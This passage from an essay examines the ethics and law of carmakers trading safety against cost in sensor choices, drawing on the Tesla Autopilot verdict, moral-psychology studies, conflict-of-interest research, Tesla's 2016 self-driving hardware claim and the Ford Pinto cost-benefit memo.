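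In August 2025 a Florida jury applied that standard to Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

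The jurors put 67% of the responsibility on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, they valued the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Tesla's 33% share of that is $19.5 million, the amount Insurance Journal (2026) reports for her estate, alongside $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, to be split between the estate and Angulo, which brings Tesla's total to about $243 million.

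On 20 February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside. Electrek reports that she ruled the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that backs Tesla's appeal, lists the case as pending. Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over crash data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Those violations concern how Tesla treated the victims after the crash and do not bear on why it designed Autopilot as it did.

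One argument on appeal is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, adds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weaker than it sounds because a firm's share of the fault for a crash does not measure its attitude. A company could knowingly ignore a danger and still contribute less to a particular death than a driver who was looking for his phone.

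It is harder to say whether Tesla knowingly ignored a danger, and Florida courts have not always let a jury decide. In a suit over Jeremy Banner, who died in a Model 3 in 2019, a state appeals court overturned a ruling that had allowed jurors to consider punitive damages, according to EVMagz, a trade site. Neither case tests the camera-only strategy, because Tesla had not yet removed radar from its cars.

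The Florida standard also gives only partial support to the idea that motive matters. Punitive damages depend on whether the company was indifferent to people's safety, so a firm that ignored a known danger out of laziness would be as exposed to them as one that ignored it out of greed. Because these damages come on top of liability, people who think motive is irrelevant to permissibility can say that the law separates the risks of a design from the designer's state of mind, as they do.

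### How people judge firms that act for profit

Experiments on ordinary people's judgements are relevant to how a jury is likely to judge a case like this. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. In the other, the programme will raise profits and help the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent to the environment.

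Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about an army lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. Across both experiments, people rated the blame the man in charge deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6 when the result was bad, and the praise he deserved at 1.4 when it was good.

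Later researchers have mostly confirmed the result. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the benefit intentional. The gap was wider among managers. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students, but only 26 students read each of the 16 stories.

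Under the doctrine of double effect, the chairman foresees the damage but does not intend it. Most people still call it intentional, roughly as one would expect if they see indifference to a known harm as close to aiming at it. An executive who said the same thing about pedestrians in dark clothes could expect to be judged harshly. But Knobe varied only whether the side effect was good or bad. No version had a chairman who regretted the harm but went ahead anyway, so the answers do not show how much the chairman's indifference affected people's judgments.

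The economist Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, studied a decision closer to the choice of a sensor. He asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. In some versions, the company had analysed the risks and costs of a safety improvement before deciding against it, and the method of analysis varied. Companies that had done an analysis faced punitive damages more often. Using government agencies' methods did not protect them, and those that had put a higher value on a life received heavier penalties, because jurors took that value as a starting point for the award.

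Viscusi thinks real juries do the same. In 1994 a six-year-old boy, Sergio Jimenez, died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a better latch, which would have cost $100,000 in tooling and 50 cents a vehicle, but judged the risk insignificant. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out. In Viscusi's view, jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, when they should compare the cost for all the vehicles with all the deaths the change would prevent.

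Psychologists have found a similar harshness towards people who do good for gain. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, had 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. On a nine-point scale of morality, they rated him 4.75 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop. Another of the paper's four experiments described a business owner who spends millions on either charity or advertising to attract customers. Readers rated him 5.70 for the charity and 6.34 for the advertising, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

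If people reason about cars in this way, Kant's robotaxi company could be judged more harshly for fitting a lidar to attract passengers than for spending the same money on billboards. Newman and Cain argue that a selfish good deed makes people imagine the same deed done unselfishly, and the actor falls short of that standard. People don't think to compare an advertiser with a donor. When the researchers pointed out to each group the comparison it had missed, the ranking reversed, and the donor scored 6.53 to the advertiser's 5.49.

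Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, suggests that people are trying to keep praise and trust from those who claim them without having made a sacrifice. In a repeat of the volunteering story with 798 participants, the man at the shelter again scored lower, 4.63 against 5.33. If he told the woman at the start why he was there, the gap disappeared. In another experiment, a resort owner cleaned a beach only to attract tourists, and participants rated him as less moral when he advertised the clean-up than when he kept quiet about it. This suggests that much of the resentment toward carmakers may concern what they say about their sensors, and that a company might avoid it by admitting that it added a lidar to sell more rides.

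### Why the findings do not settle the question

These studies describe how people judge but do not establish that the judgements are correct. Agreement among thousands of people would not establish this either, because people can share an error, as when nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether people who call the chairman's harm intentional are making a mistake.

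Newman and Cain's results give a reason to doubt the participants' moral judgement. A group that read about both the shelter and the coffee shop rated the two men about equally moral and the work at the shelter more beneficial. A judgement that disappears when people see the alternative is a poor guide to whether the act was wrong, though it may still reflect, for example, how far to trust the man next time.

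Viscusi's result is a problem even for those who think that disregard for life is itself wrong. If the wrong lies in treating lives as negligible, a company that valued them highly should have fared better than one that valued them little, but it fared worse. He also warns that punishing firms for analysis may teach them not to do any. When General Motors investigated its defective ignition switches, which caused at least thirteen deaths, its 315-page report mentioned no study of their safety. Viscusi attributes the neglect to the industry's earlier experience in court, which is plausible but difficult to prove.

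The psychologist MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, doubted that the mock jurors were simply confused. Viscusi blamed hindsight, the tendency to think after an accident that it was easy to foresee. But every participant in his experiment knew about the accident, and he did not show that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident any more likely. The jurors may instead have objected to trading lives against money at all. If so, their disagreement with Viscusi is moral, and no survey can resolve it.

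Philosophers cannot dismiss intuitions altogether, because Sverdlik's argument starts from the intuition that the racist refusal to shake hands is wrong. But this intuition holds up when we compare the racist to the man with a cold, because the difference between them becomes clearer.

### Mixed motives

This view assumes that a firm has one motive that critics can identify, but most corporate decisions have several. Karpathy's case against radar, for instance, was about both money and safety. Tesla's engineers may have wanted a simpler system while its accountants wanted a cheaper one. If any profit motive made a decision wrong, every decision about sensors would be wrong, including Waymo's.

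A better approach is to ask whether the firm would have made the same choice without the commercial gain. The saving did not cause the decision if Tesla would have removed radar anyway. If Tesla would otherwise have kept radar, the saving was decisive, and critics can fairly ask whether it was a good enough reason to expose other people to the risk.

Cost can be a good reason to leave out a sensor. Almost any firm would fit a free lidar, but that does not show that firms declining one at $200 are acting wrongly. A more revealing question is whether a firm would still leave the lidar out if it had to pass the whole saving on to buyers as a lower price. Birch would, because it wanted to make emergency braking affordable, but Ash would no longer have a reason to.

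It also helps to ask what a firm would have done if the evidence had been different but the saving the same. A firm might remove radar because it sincerely believes that radar causes crashes, but also be willing to remove it for the money alone. Profit would not be decisive, because the firm would make the same choice without the saving. But it would also remove radar if its tests showed that radar saved lives, so its concern for safety would not protect anybody if that concern conflicted with its interests. This is closer to disregard for safety than merely being glad of the money is.

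Lidar now costs a small fraction of what it did in 2016, and Tesla still does not use it. If price had been the only reason, the company's resistance should have weakened. Tesla may believe that cameras are enough. But Musk has ridiculed lidar in public, so adopting it now would damage his reputation, and it would still cost a large carmaker many millions. A thought experiment that removes the commercial gain from this example has to remove the reputational gain as well.

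Kant doubted that people could be certain even of their own motives, and outsiders know far less about a company's. They can at best judge what the company would probably have done in other circumstances, from its records and from how it behaved when its interests changed. A company can make this easier if its board writes down, before the tests, how many extra missed obstacles would make it keep the radar. Anyone who later sees the results can then tell whether the evidence could have changed the board's mind.

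## Treating the firm's incentive as evidence about its claims

Outsiders can seldom find out whether a firm like Ash would have kept the lidar if leaving it out had saved nothing. On a third view of motive, they don't need to know this to judge the firm's claims. People who hold this view agree with Judith Jarvis Thomson and Scanlon that an incentive does not make a decision wrong. They add that a firm with money or reputation at stake will tend to call its sensors safe whether or not they are, so its word should count for less than that of a tester who has nothing to gain.

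### Primary and secondary interests

Medicine has the most developed version of this idea, because doctors who test drugs often take money from the companies that make them. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the standard account in 1993. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick 2003) quotes his definition, which says that a professional has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence her judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research.

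Under this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has one even when she gives a patient excellent advice against surgery. Dennis Thompson did not think secondary interests were illegitimate in themselves, and he thought some were a necessary part of professional life. But other people usually can't tell whether money has swayed a particular judgment, so he favoured rules requiring everyone in the same position to declare the interest or stay out of the decision. A hospital can enforce such a rule without accusing anyone of bad faith.

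When a carmaker chooses sensors, the primary interest is the safety of the people in and around the car. The secondary interests include the price of parts, the launch date, the share price and the reputation of anyone who has made a public prediction. Dennis Thompson explained that rules concentrate on financial interests because they are easier to measure than other interests, not because they do more harm. A regulator can look up how many shares an executive owns, but cannot measure how much it would hurt Musk's reputation to fit lidar, which he called "a fool's errand".

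Declaring a financial interest also helps less in this case than in medicine. Patients may not know that their doctor takes money from a drug company, but people know that Tesla sells cars. They already know to discount what the company says about its cameras, but they need to know by how much.

### How large the discount should be

Suppose that 100 out of 200 sets of sensors are safe. A neutral tester calls 90 of the safe sets safe, and mistakenly says the same of 10 unsafe ones. Of the 100 sets the tester calls safe, 90 are safe, so hearing "safe" from the tester raises the chance that a set is safe from 50% to 90%.

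An interested firm calls 95 of the safe sets safe, but also 70 of the unsafe ones. It is right in 95 of the 165 cases where it says "safe", so its claim raises the chance that a set is safe to only about 58%. Most of these claims are true, but they are weak evidence because the firm would probably have said the same thing about an unsafe car.

The general rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is that a statement multiplies the odds by a ratio:

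odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

For the tester's "safe" the ratio is 90 to 10, or 9. For the firm's it is 95 to 70, or about 1.4.

The firm says "unsafe" of 30 unsafe sets and 5 safe ones, so when it says this, the set is about 86% likely to be unsafe. That is nearly as convincing as the same verdict from the neutral tester. A firm's admissions therefore deserve much more weight than its assurances. When Thirumalai of Waymo said that no comparable safety figures existed to settle whether camera-only cars were safe enough, he gave up a point his employer would have liked to make, which makes him easier to believe. For the same reason, Musk's private message of May 2021 that vision with high-resolution radar would beat vision alone deserves more weight than his public posts in 2025 about sensor contention.

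If Tesla makes the same claim in a post, on an earnings call and at a conference, listeners should multiply their odds by 1.4 only once, because all three statements come from the same interested party. A statement from a firm with the opposite interest counts separately. If Waymo is as biased towards calling camera-only cars unsafe as Tesla is towards calling them safe, and both make their claims, the two cancel out and the listener is back at 50%.

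All of this depends on invented percentages, especially the 70. If the firm called only 30 of the unsafe sets safe, its claim would raise the chance that a set is safe to 76%. If it called every set safe, the chance would stay at 50%. So it matters a good deal how much people's interests actually distort what they say.

### Evidence that interests bend honest judgment

A firm that calls an unsafe car safe may be lying, or its engineers may have come to believe the claim. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people played the two sides of a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same file and then tried to settle. Each tended to think that an outcome favouring its own side was fair, and this bias caused negotiations to fail. Pairs who learned which side they were on only after reading the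 file settled more often, which suggests that people who already know their side give more weight to the facts that help it. The paper also reports the bias in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

An engineer who reads test logs after her company has announced that cameras are enough may interpret them in the company's favor, like someone who knows her side before reading a case file. The company could reduce this bias by having analysts compare crashes and near misses without knowing which cars had radar.

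Professional training does not remove the bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four biggest American accounting firms five accounting cases that had no clear answer under the rules. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had reason to be careful, because all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

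In a second experiment, 112 people acted out the sale of an invented company. The buyer and the seller each had an agent who advised them on its value. Afterwards each agent gave the researchers a private estimate, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents realised that their role had influenced them, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

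The way the researchers paid the agents did not reliably change these private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, leaned towards their own side. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to someone with a known preference swayed people more than money did. If that holds in a car company, engineers whose bonuses no longer depend on removing radar still won't be neutral, because they will know what their boss wants to hear. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of influence "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how much it has affected them.

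This matters inside the firm too. Executives who ask their own vision team whether cameras are enough are hearing from an interested party, so their evidence is weaker than it seems. If they know this and put the car on the road without an independent check, they may be acting wrongly, just as Ash would be if it tested only on dry nights.

The effects in these experiments are not very large. Both groups of auditors rejected most of the accounts they saw, and the agents were mostly people in their twenties guessing at a value for small payments. Engineers with thousands of hours of test data have less room to persuade themselves.

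Medical trials are a closer comparison, because they also involve firms testing their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although the reviewers rated the evidence for the second figure as low quality. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

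The usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference. Random assignment of patients to groups was no worse in sponsored studies, and blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received the treatment, was better. A sponsor can do both well and still compare its product with a weak rival. Similarly, Tesla's comparison of cameras with and without radar could be flawless and still cover only the radar it already had.

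*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of that gap may not be bias, because companies may pay for trials of the drugs they have most reason to expect will work.

The Cochrane figure of 1.27 allows a rough check on the invented firm, which called 165 sets safe where the neutral tester called 100 safe, making it 1.65 times as likely to give a favourable verdict. A firm with a ratio of 1.27 that still recognised 95 of the safe sets would call 32 of the unsafe ones safe, and its word would raise the chance of safety to about 75%. I would not rely on this number, since drug companies publish under rules that don't apply to carmakers' internal tests, and the gap for carmakers may be wider. But it suggests that the invented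 firm's 58% reflects a fairly harsh discount, and that a listener needs a special reason to give an interested firm's word no weight.

### Reputation and escalating commitment

Money can bias a judgment before a decision is made. Once someone has defended the decision in public, reputation may also make it hard to reverse. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested a version of this in 1976. He asked business students to imagine that they managed a struggling company's investments and had $10 million to spend on research and development in one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two.

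Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report in *Escalation Bias* that students who had made the first choice of division themselves gave it 64.8% of the new money if they learned it had done badly, and 46.0% if they learned it had done well. The difference was smaller when somebody else had made the first choice. Staw's explanation, which he called escalation of commitment, is that people put more into a failing course of action to justify having chosen it.

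The result has not held up well. When Armstrong and colleagues changed the investment to advertising, students gave their division 57.8% after bad news and 58.8% after good news, and five of their seven comparisons showed no escalation. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), 365 Polish speakers given Staw's own scenario put more money into whichever division had done better, no matter who had chosen it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support" for Staw.

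Staw's experiment also does not show that the students who escalated were wrong, because they did not have enough information to work out the best investment. A struggling division sometimes needs more money. Likewise, Tesla's decision to put more computing power and data into its cameras after disappointing results could be stubbornness or the right response to a problem that more data will solve.

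The laboratory experiment also left out most of what makes reputation powerful, since the students had no career that depended on their choice. Armstrong and colleagues mention a simpler reason why managers stay with failing projects, which doesn't require any bias. A manager whose future depends on having no bad decisions on record may benefit from keeping a project going until it succeeds, even if his company would do better to stop. I find this a more convincing explanation of how an executive gets stuck with a sensor strategy than anything in Staw's figures.

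### Tesla's promise of 2016

On 19 October 2016, Tesla (2016) announced that every car it built from then on would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. The hardware was eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a new computer. Tesla boasted that the system could see in every direction and "on wavelengths that go far beyond the human senses", which is hard to reconcile with its later argument that eyes and a brain are enough. On a press call that day, Musk said the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", according to The Drive's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Made His Big Announcement*. Level 5, the top of the industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

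Nobody knew at the time what hardware a self-driving car would need, because nobody had written software that could drive one everywhere. The new cars even lacked automatic emergency braking until Tesla had calibrated it. Tesla worded its prediction as a fact about a car the customer could order that day.

The prediction failed. In 2019 Tesla introduced a faster computer, Hardware 3, and fitted it free to older cars whose owners had paid for Full Self-Driving. A fourth generation followed in 2023. Electrek reports that Tesla has since confirmed that cars with Hardware 3 will not drive without supervision either, so the weaker computers of 2016 could not. Tesla plans to refit those cars at small dedicated sites, though Electrek doubts this will happen. The confirmation is a statement against interest, because it exposed Tesla to claims from millions of owners, so there is little reason to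 doubt it.

Owners have sued Tesla, mainly over its claim that the cars had everything they needed except validated software, according to CleanTechnica's *What's the Status of Class Action Lawsuit on Tesla Full Self Driving* (2026). In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed two groups of drivers who had bought Full Self-Driving to sue as classes, meaning that a few people could bring one case on behalf of everyone in their group. The classes included only Californians who were not bound by Tesla's arbitration agreement. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025) reports her view that thousands of people had probably seen the hardware claim, which stayed on Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. Tushnet's *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) reports as undisputed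 that Tesla had not even applied for permission to deploy a Level 3 car in California. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the system rather than the human does the driving.

Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order on 16 October 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the judges found no proof that every member of the classes had seen the same statement on the website. The court did not rule on whether the statement was true. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard and let them proceed.

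Other cases continue. Lawyers filed a related *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 June, attaching a copy of Tesla's website from January 2017 under the heading "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars". In Australia, buyers of the Model 3 and Model Y accuse Tesla of misleading them about self-driving, battery range and braking for no reason. *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (Levine, 2025), revised in August 2026, describes that case as active, with no settlement. A few individual owners have won refunds in small claims courts or arbitration.

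A firm that expects to pay for a false claim has a reason not to make it, so the law affects how far buyers can trust what a firm says. If the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, many owners will have to sue individually, for sums that may not cover a lawyer's fees. The threat of liability will then do less to deter false promises, and buyers will have to be more skeptical of them.

The promise also makes it awkward for Tesla to add a sensor. If a new model came with lidar, every owner of an older car could ask whether that car had ever had "the hardware needed". Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to limit this kind of deterrent. Under the rule, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker negligent. It is less clear how much the rule would help a company accused of false advertising, and it does not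 stop customers or journalists from drawing their own conclusions.

On the other hand, Tesla has already dropped a public position on sensors. It praised radar in 2016 and removed it five years later, so it can evidently change its mind. But that change saved money and moved towards what Musk believed about cameras. The one change in the other direction was the high-resolution radar that Miller reports in cars from late 2023. Tesla didn't announce it, and Musk later said that the company had turned its radars off. We would expect this from a company that finds it embarrassing to need radar, but also from one that tried a better radar and found that it didn't help.

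### When discounting goes too far

Waymo has as much reason to call cameras inadequate as Tesla has to call them sufficient. Waymo's cars cost more to equip, and it can justify the expense only if the extra sensors matter. Lidar makers have an even more obvious interest. Anyone who discounts Musk's opinion of lidar but accepts Waymo's is favoring one interested party over another.

Reputation can also make a firm more truthful. A robotaxi company depends on the trust of passengers and regulators, and may lose it after one serious crash or one misleading account of it, as Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, found in 2023. If fear of that loss led the firm in the example to call only 20 of the 100 unsafe sets safe, its claim that a set is safe would raise the chance that the set is safe to 83%. This fear works less well the longer the truth takes to come out. Fatal crashes are rare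 per mile driven, so a small fleet can run for a long time before a mistaken claim is exposed, and the executive who made the claim may have left by then.

Fear of looking reckless can also distort a firm's choice of sensors. A firm whose engineers consider a sensor useless may still keep it because removing it would make headlines, and then defend it in public as essential. Listeners should discount that claim in the same way as a claim that cheap sensors are enough.

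In the arithmetic above, the interested firm's claim that its product was safe still raised the chance that it was safe from 50% to 58%. So Tesla calling its cameras safe is not a reason to conclude that they are dangerous, unless there is reason to think that Tesla says so more often when they are dangerous. Nor is it a reason to reject an independent test that agrees with the company.

This dispute has already taken place in medicine. In *We don't know whether conflicts of interest influence researchers*, Angell (2016), a former editor in chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, recounts that the journal's national correspondent had called critics of researchers' ties to drug companies "pharmascolds". Angell's answer was that we may not know whether such ties influence researchers, but we certainly know that they might. That possibility justifies giving a finding less weight and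 asking for a second opinion, but not calling the finding false.

The discount also applies only to testimony, so it applies to Karpathy's report of Tesla's radar tests but not to his list of the drawbacks of an extra sensor. The report may need a smaller discount than the stronger claim he made in 2021, when he still worked at Tesla. He may have claimed less after he left because he no longer had a product to defend, though the buyers' and sellers' agents kept favouring their own side after their work for it was done.

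Critics affect the incentives they complain about. If they would treat a lidar on a new Tesla as proof that the company had been wrong all along, they give Tesla another reason not to fit one.

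## How much public risk may be traded for cost, speed or market share

Even when a company's tests are honest and the results are public, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, asked whether a manufacturer should choose a cheap sensor over an expensive one if that makes accidents more likely. They wrote that nobody can correct a fully self-driving car when it makes a wrong decision, that such a decision may kill someone, and that choosing a cheap component "could therefore be ethically unacceptable".

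A general rule against trading safety for cost can't work, because engineers could improve almost any part of a car with more money. Waymo's newest system has one lidar fewer than its predecessor, and nobody could call that wrong without knowing what the extra lidar added. Viscusi points out that cars built like tanks would kill fewer people but cost more and burn more fuel. A company therefore has to know how much extra danger a given saving can justify, and whether it matters who faces the danger.

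### Putting a price on a precaution

American lawyers often start from a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner was negligent if

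B < P × L

The accident happened in January, when the days were short and wartime traffic crowded the harbour, so Hand thought it fair to require someone on board during working hours.

When the formula is applied to a sensor, P is the amount by which the sensor reduces the chance of a crash, since no sensor prevents every crash. If Ash's $200 lidar would prevent one death over the life of 100,000 cars, and Ash values that death at the $3 million its lawyers expect to pay, P × L is $30 a car, so Ash may leave the lidar out. Leaving it out would be negligent only if the lidar would prevent at least seven deaths.

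The answer changes if Ash uses the government's figure for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department updates every year, now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. One prevented death is then worth $142 a car and two are worth $284, so two are enough to require the lidar. (Both calculations leave out injuries, which would strengthen the case for it.)

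Economists derive the value of a statistical life mostly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. In Viscusi's example, a worker receives an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death. Each year, 10,000 such workers receive $9.1 million in total, and on average one of them dies. The $9.1 million is the sum of what many workers receive for accepting a small risk, not an amount for which any one of them agreed to die.

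Viscusi thinks companies were wrong to use court awards, rather than the value of a statistical life, to decide how much to spend on safety. An award for a death mainly replaces the family's lost income, while estimates of the value of a statistical life are around ten times a worker's lifetime earnings. A company that uses awards will therefore reject many precautions that the people at risk would have wanted to pay for.

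He applies the same reasoning to General Motors' defective ignition switch. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, but did not begin one until 2014. At $9.1 million each, the thirteen deaths that GM acknowledged come to $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted fifty death claims, which would come to $455 million at the same value per death. The regulator could fine GM no more than $35 million for failing to report the defect.

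Many people dislike putting a price on a life, but even those who refuse to do so have to stop adding precautions somewhere. Viscusi cites an example from the Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer of a regulation that would cost $100 billion and save ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million a life. Breyer calculated that someone who valued safety that highly would pay an extra $48,077 for a car that cut the risk of death by 5%, a price few buyers would pay and many could not afford.

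### Ford's fuel-leak memo

The best-known example of a carmaker putting a price on lives is the Ford Pinto, a small car sold from 1970. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to make the car's fuel tank safer because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found that the changes would not be profitable. The magazine also printed the figures, from a Ford memo on changes meant to reduce fuel leaks and fires, as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

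| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The costs are nearly three times the benefits, but only because Ford valued a life at $200,000. With the other figures held constant, the changes are worth making once a life is worth more than about $690,000. Prices have risen roughly sevenfold since Ford wrote the memo in 1973, so today's value of a life, $14.2 million, is about $2 million in 1973 dollars, which would put the benefits above $350 million. People were poorer then and would have paid less for safety, but the $2 million would have to fall by almost two thirds before the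 changes stopped being worthwhile.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected the popular account of the memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for NHTSA to argue against a proposed standard on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It covered the cars and light trucks of all manufacturers, and it estimated costs to society, not what Ford would pay in lawsuits. It did not consider rear-end collisions, which caused the fires that made the Pinto notorious, and Ford wrote it about three years after the Pinto went on sale. The figures that Mother Jones printed are consistent with Schwartz's account, since their heading refers to a rollover test and 12.5 million vehicles is far more than Ford sold in a year.

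Schwartz also found that the $200,000 figure came from NHTSA, whereas Viscusi traces it to court awards. Either way, it mainly reflected lost income. If Schwartz is right, Ford was using the regulator's own figure in an argument addressed to the regulator. That is harder to condemn as callous, although the figure was still far too low.

This correction does not clear Ford of the charge that it put savings ahead of safety in designing the Pinto. On 28 May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and it caught fire when a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. The Pinto's driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, Richard Grimshaw, who was 13, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge made Grimshaw choose between a new trial and punitive damages of $3.5 million. In *Grimshaw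 v. Ford Motor Co*, the California Court of Appeal (1981) upheld the reduced award.

The court relied on a different report, which Ford's engineers had prepared and managers discussed in April 1971. It set out what Ford would save by postponing improvements to its fuel systems. Ford's tests had shown that the Pinto's tank could leak after a collision at about 21 miles an hour. According to the court, a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crumple space would have cost $15.30 a car and kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

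The court had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Grimshaw, because he had won at trial. Ford had argued that the Galaxie was going faster than 50 miles an hour when it hit. Schwartz read the trial record and was more cautious than the court, but he also thought it plausible that Ford had rejected a set of improvements because they cost about $9 a car, knowing that more people would die.

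A rough calculation suggests that this was a bad decision even by cost-benefit standards. Mother Jones counted more than two million Pintos on the road, so the $9 improvements would have cost around $18 million. NHTSA later counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires up to the middle of 1977. If each death is valued at $200,000, preventing all 27 would have been worth $5.4 million, less than the improvements would have cost. At $2 million each, the improvements would have been worthwhile if they had prevented nine deaths. Ford did not know in 1970 how many people would die, but it had the results of its crash tests.

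So a company that weighs safety against cost does something seriously wrong only if it weighs them badly. Viscusi would like companies to do more of this analysis with better numbers, though his research on jurors suggests that courts would look unfavorably on companies that did.

### Saving lives with a cheaper car

The strongest argument for a cheap sensor set, and the one behind Birch's decision, is that decent protection in every car may save more lives than excellent protection in a few.

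Musk has gone further and claimed a moral duty to release such systems. In July 2016, after a driver had died while using Autopilot, the cycling news site road.cc reported his view that partial autonomy was already safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", and that it would be "morally reprehensible" not to release it. At a Tesla event in 2022, he said that anyone who believes autonomy reduces deaths is obliged to deploy it, even though they will be sued, because the people it saves will never know that it did. Key, a Tesla owner who had had an accident himself, made a similar argument in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He compared the software to coronavirus vaccines, which caused rare deaths but prevented many more, and concluded that "we choose the path to save the most lives".

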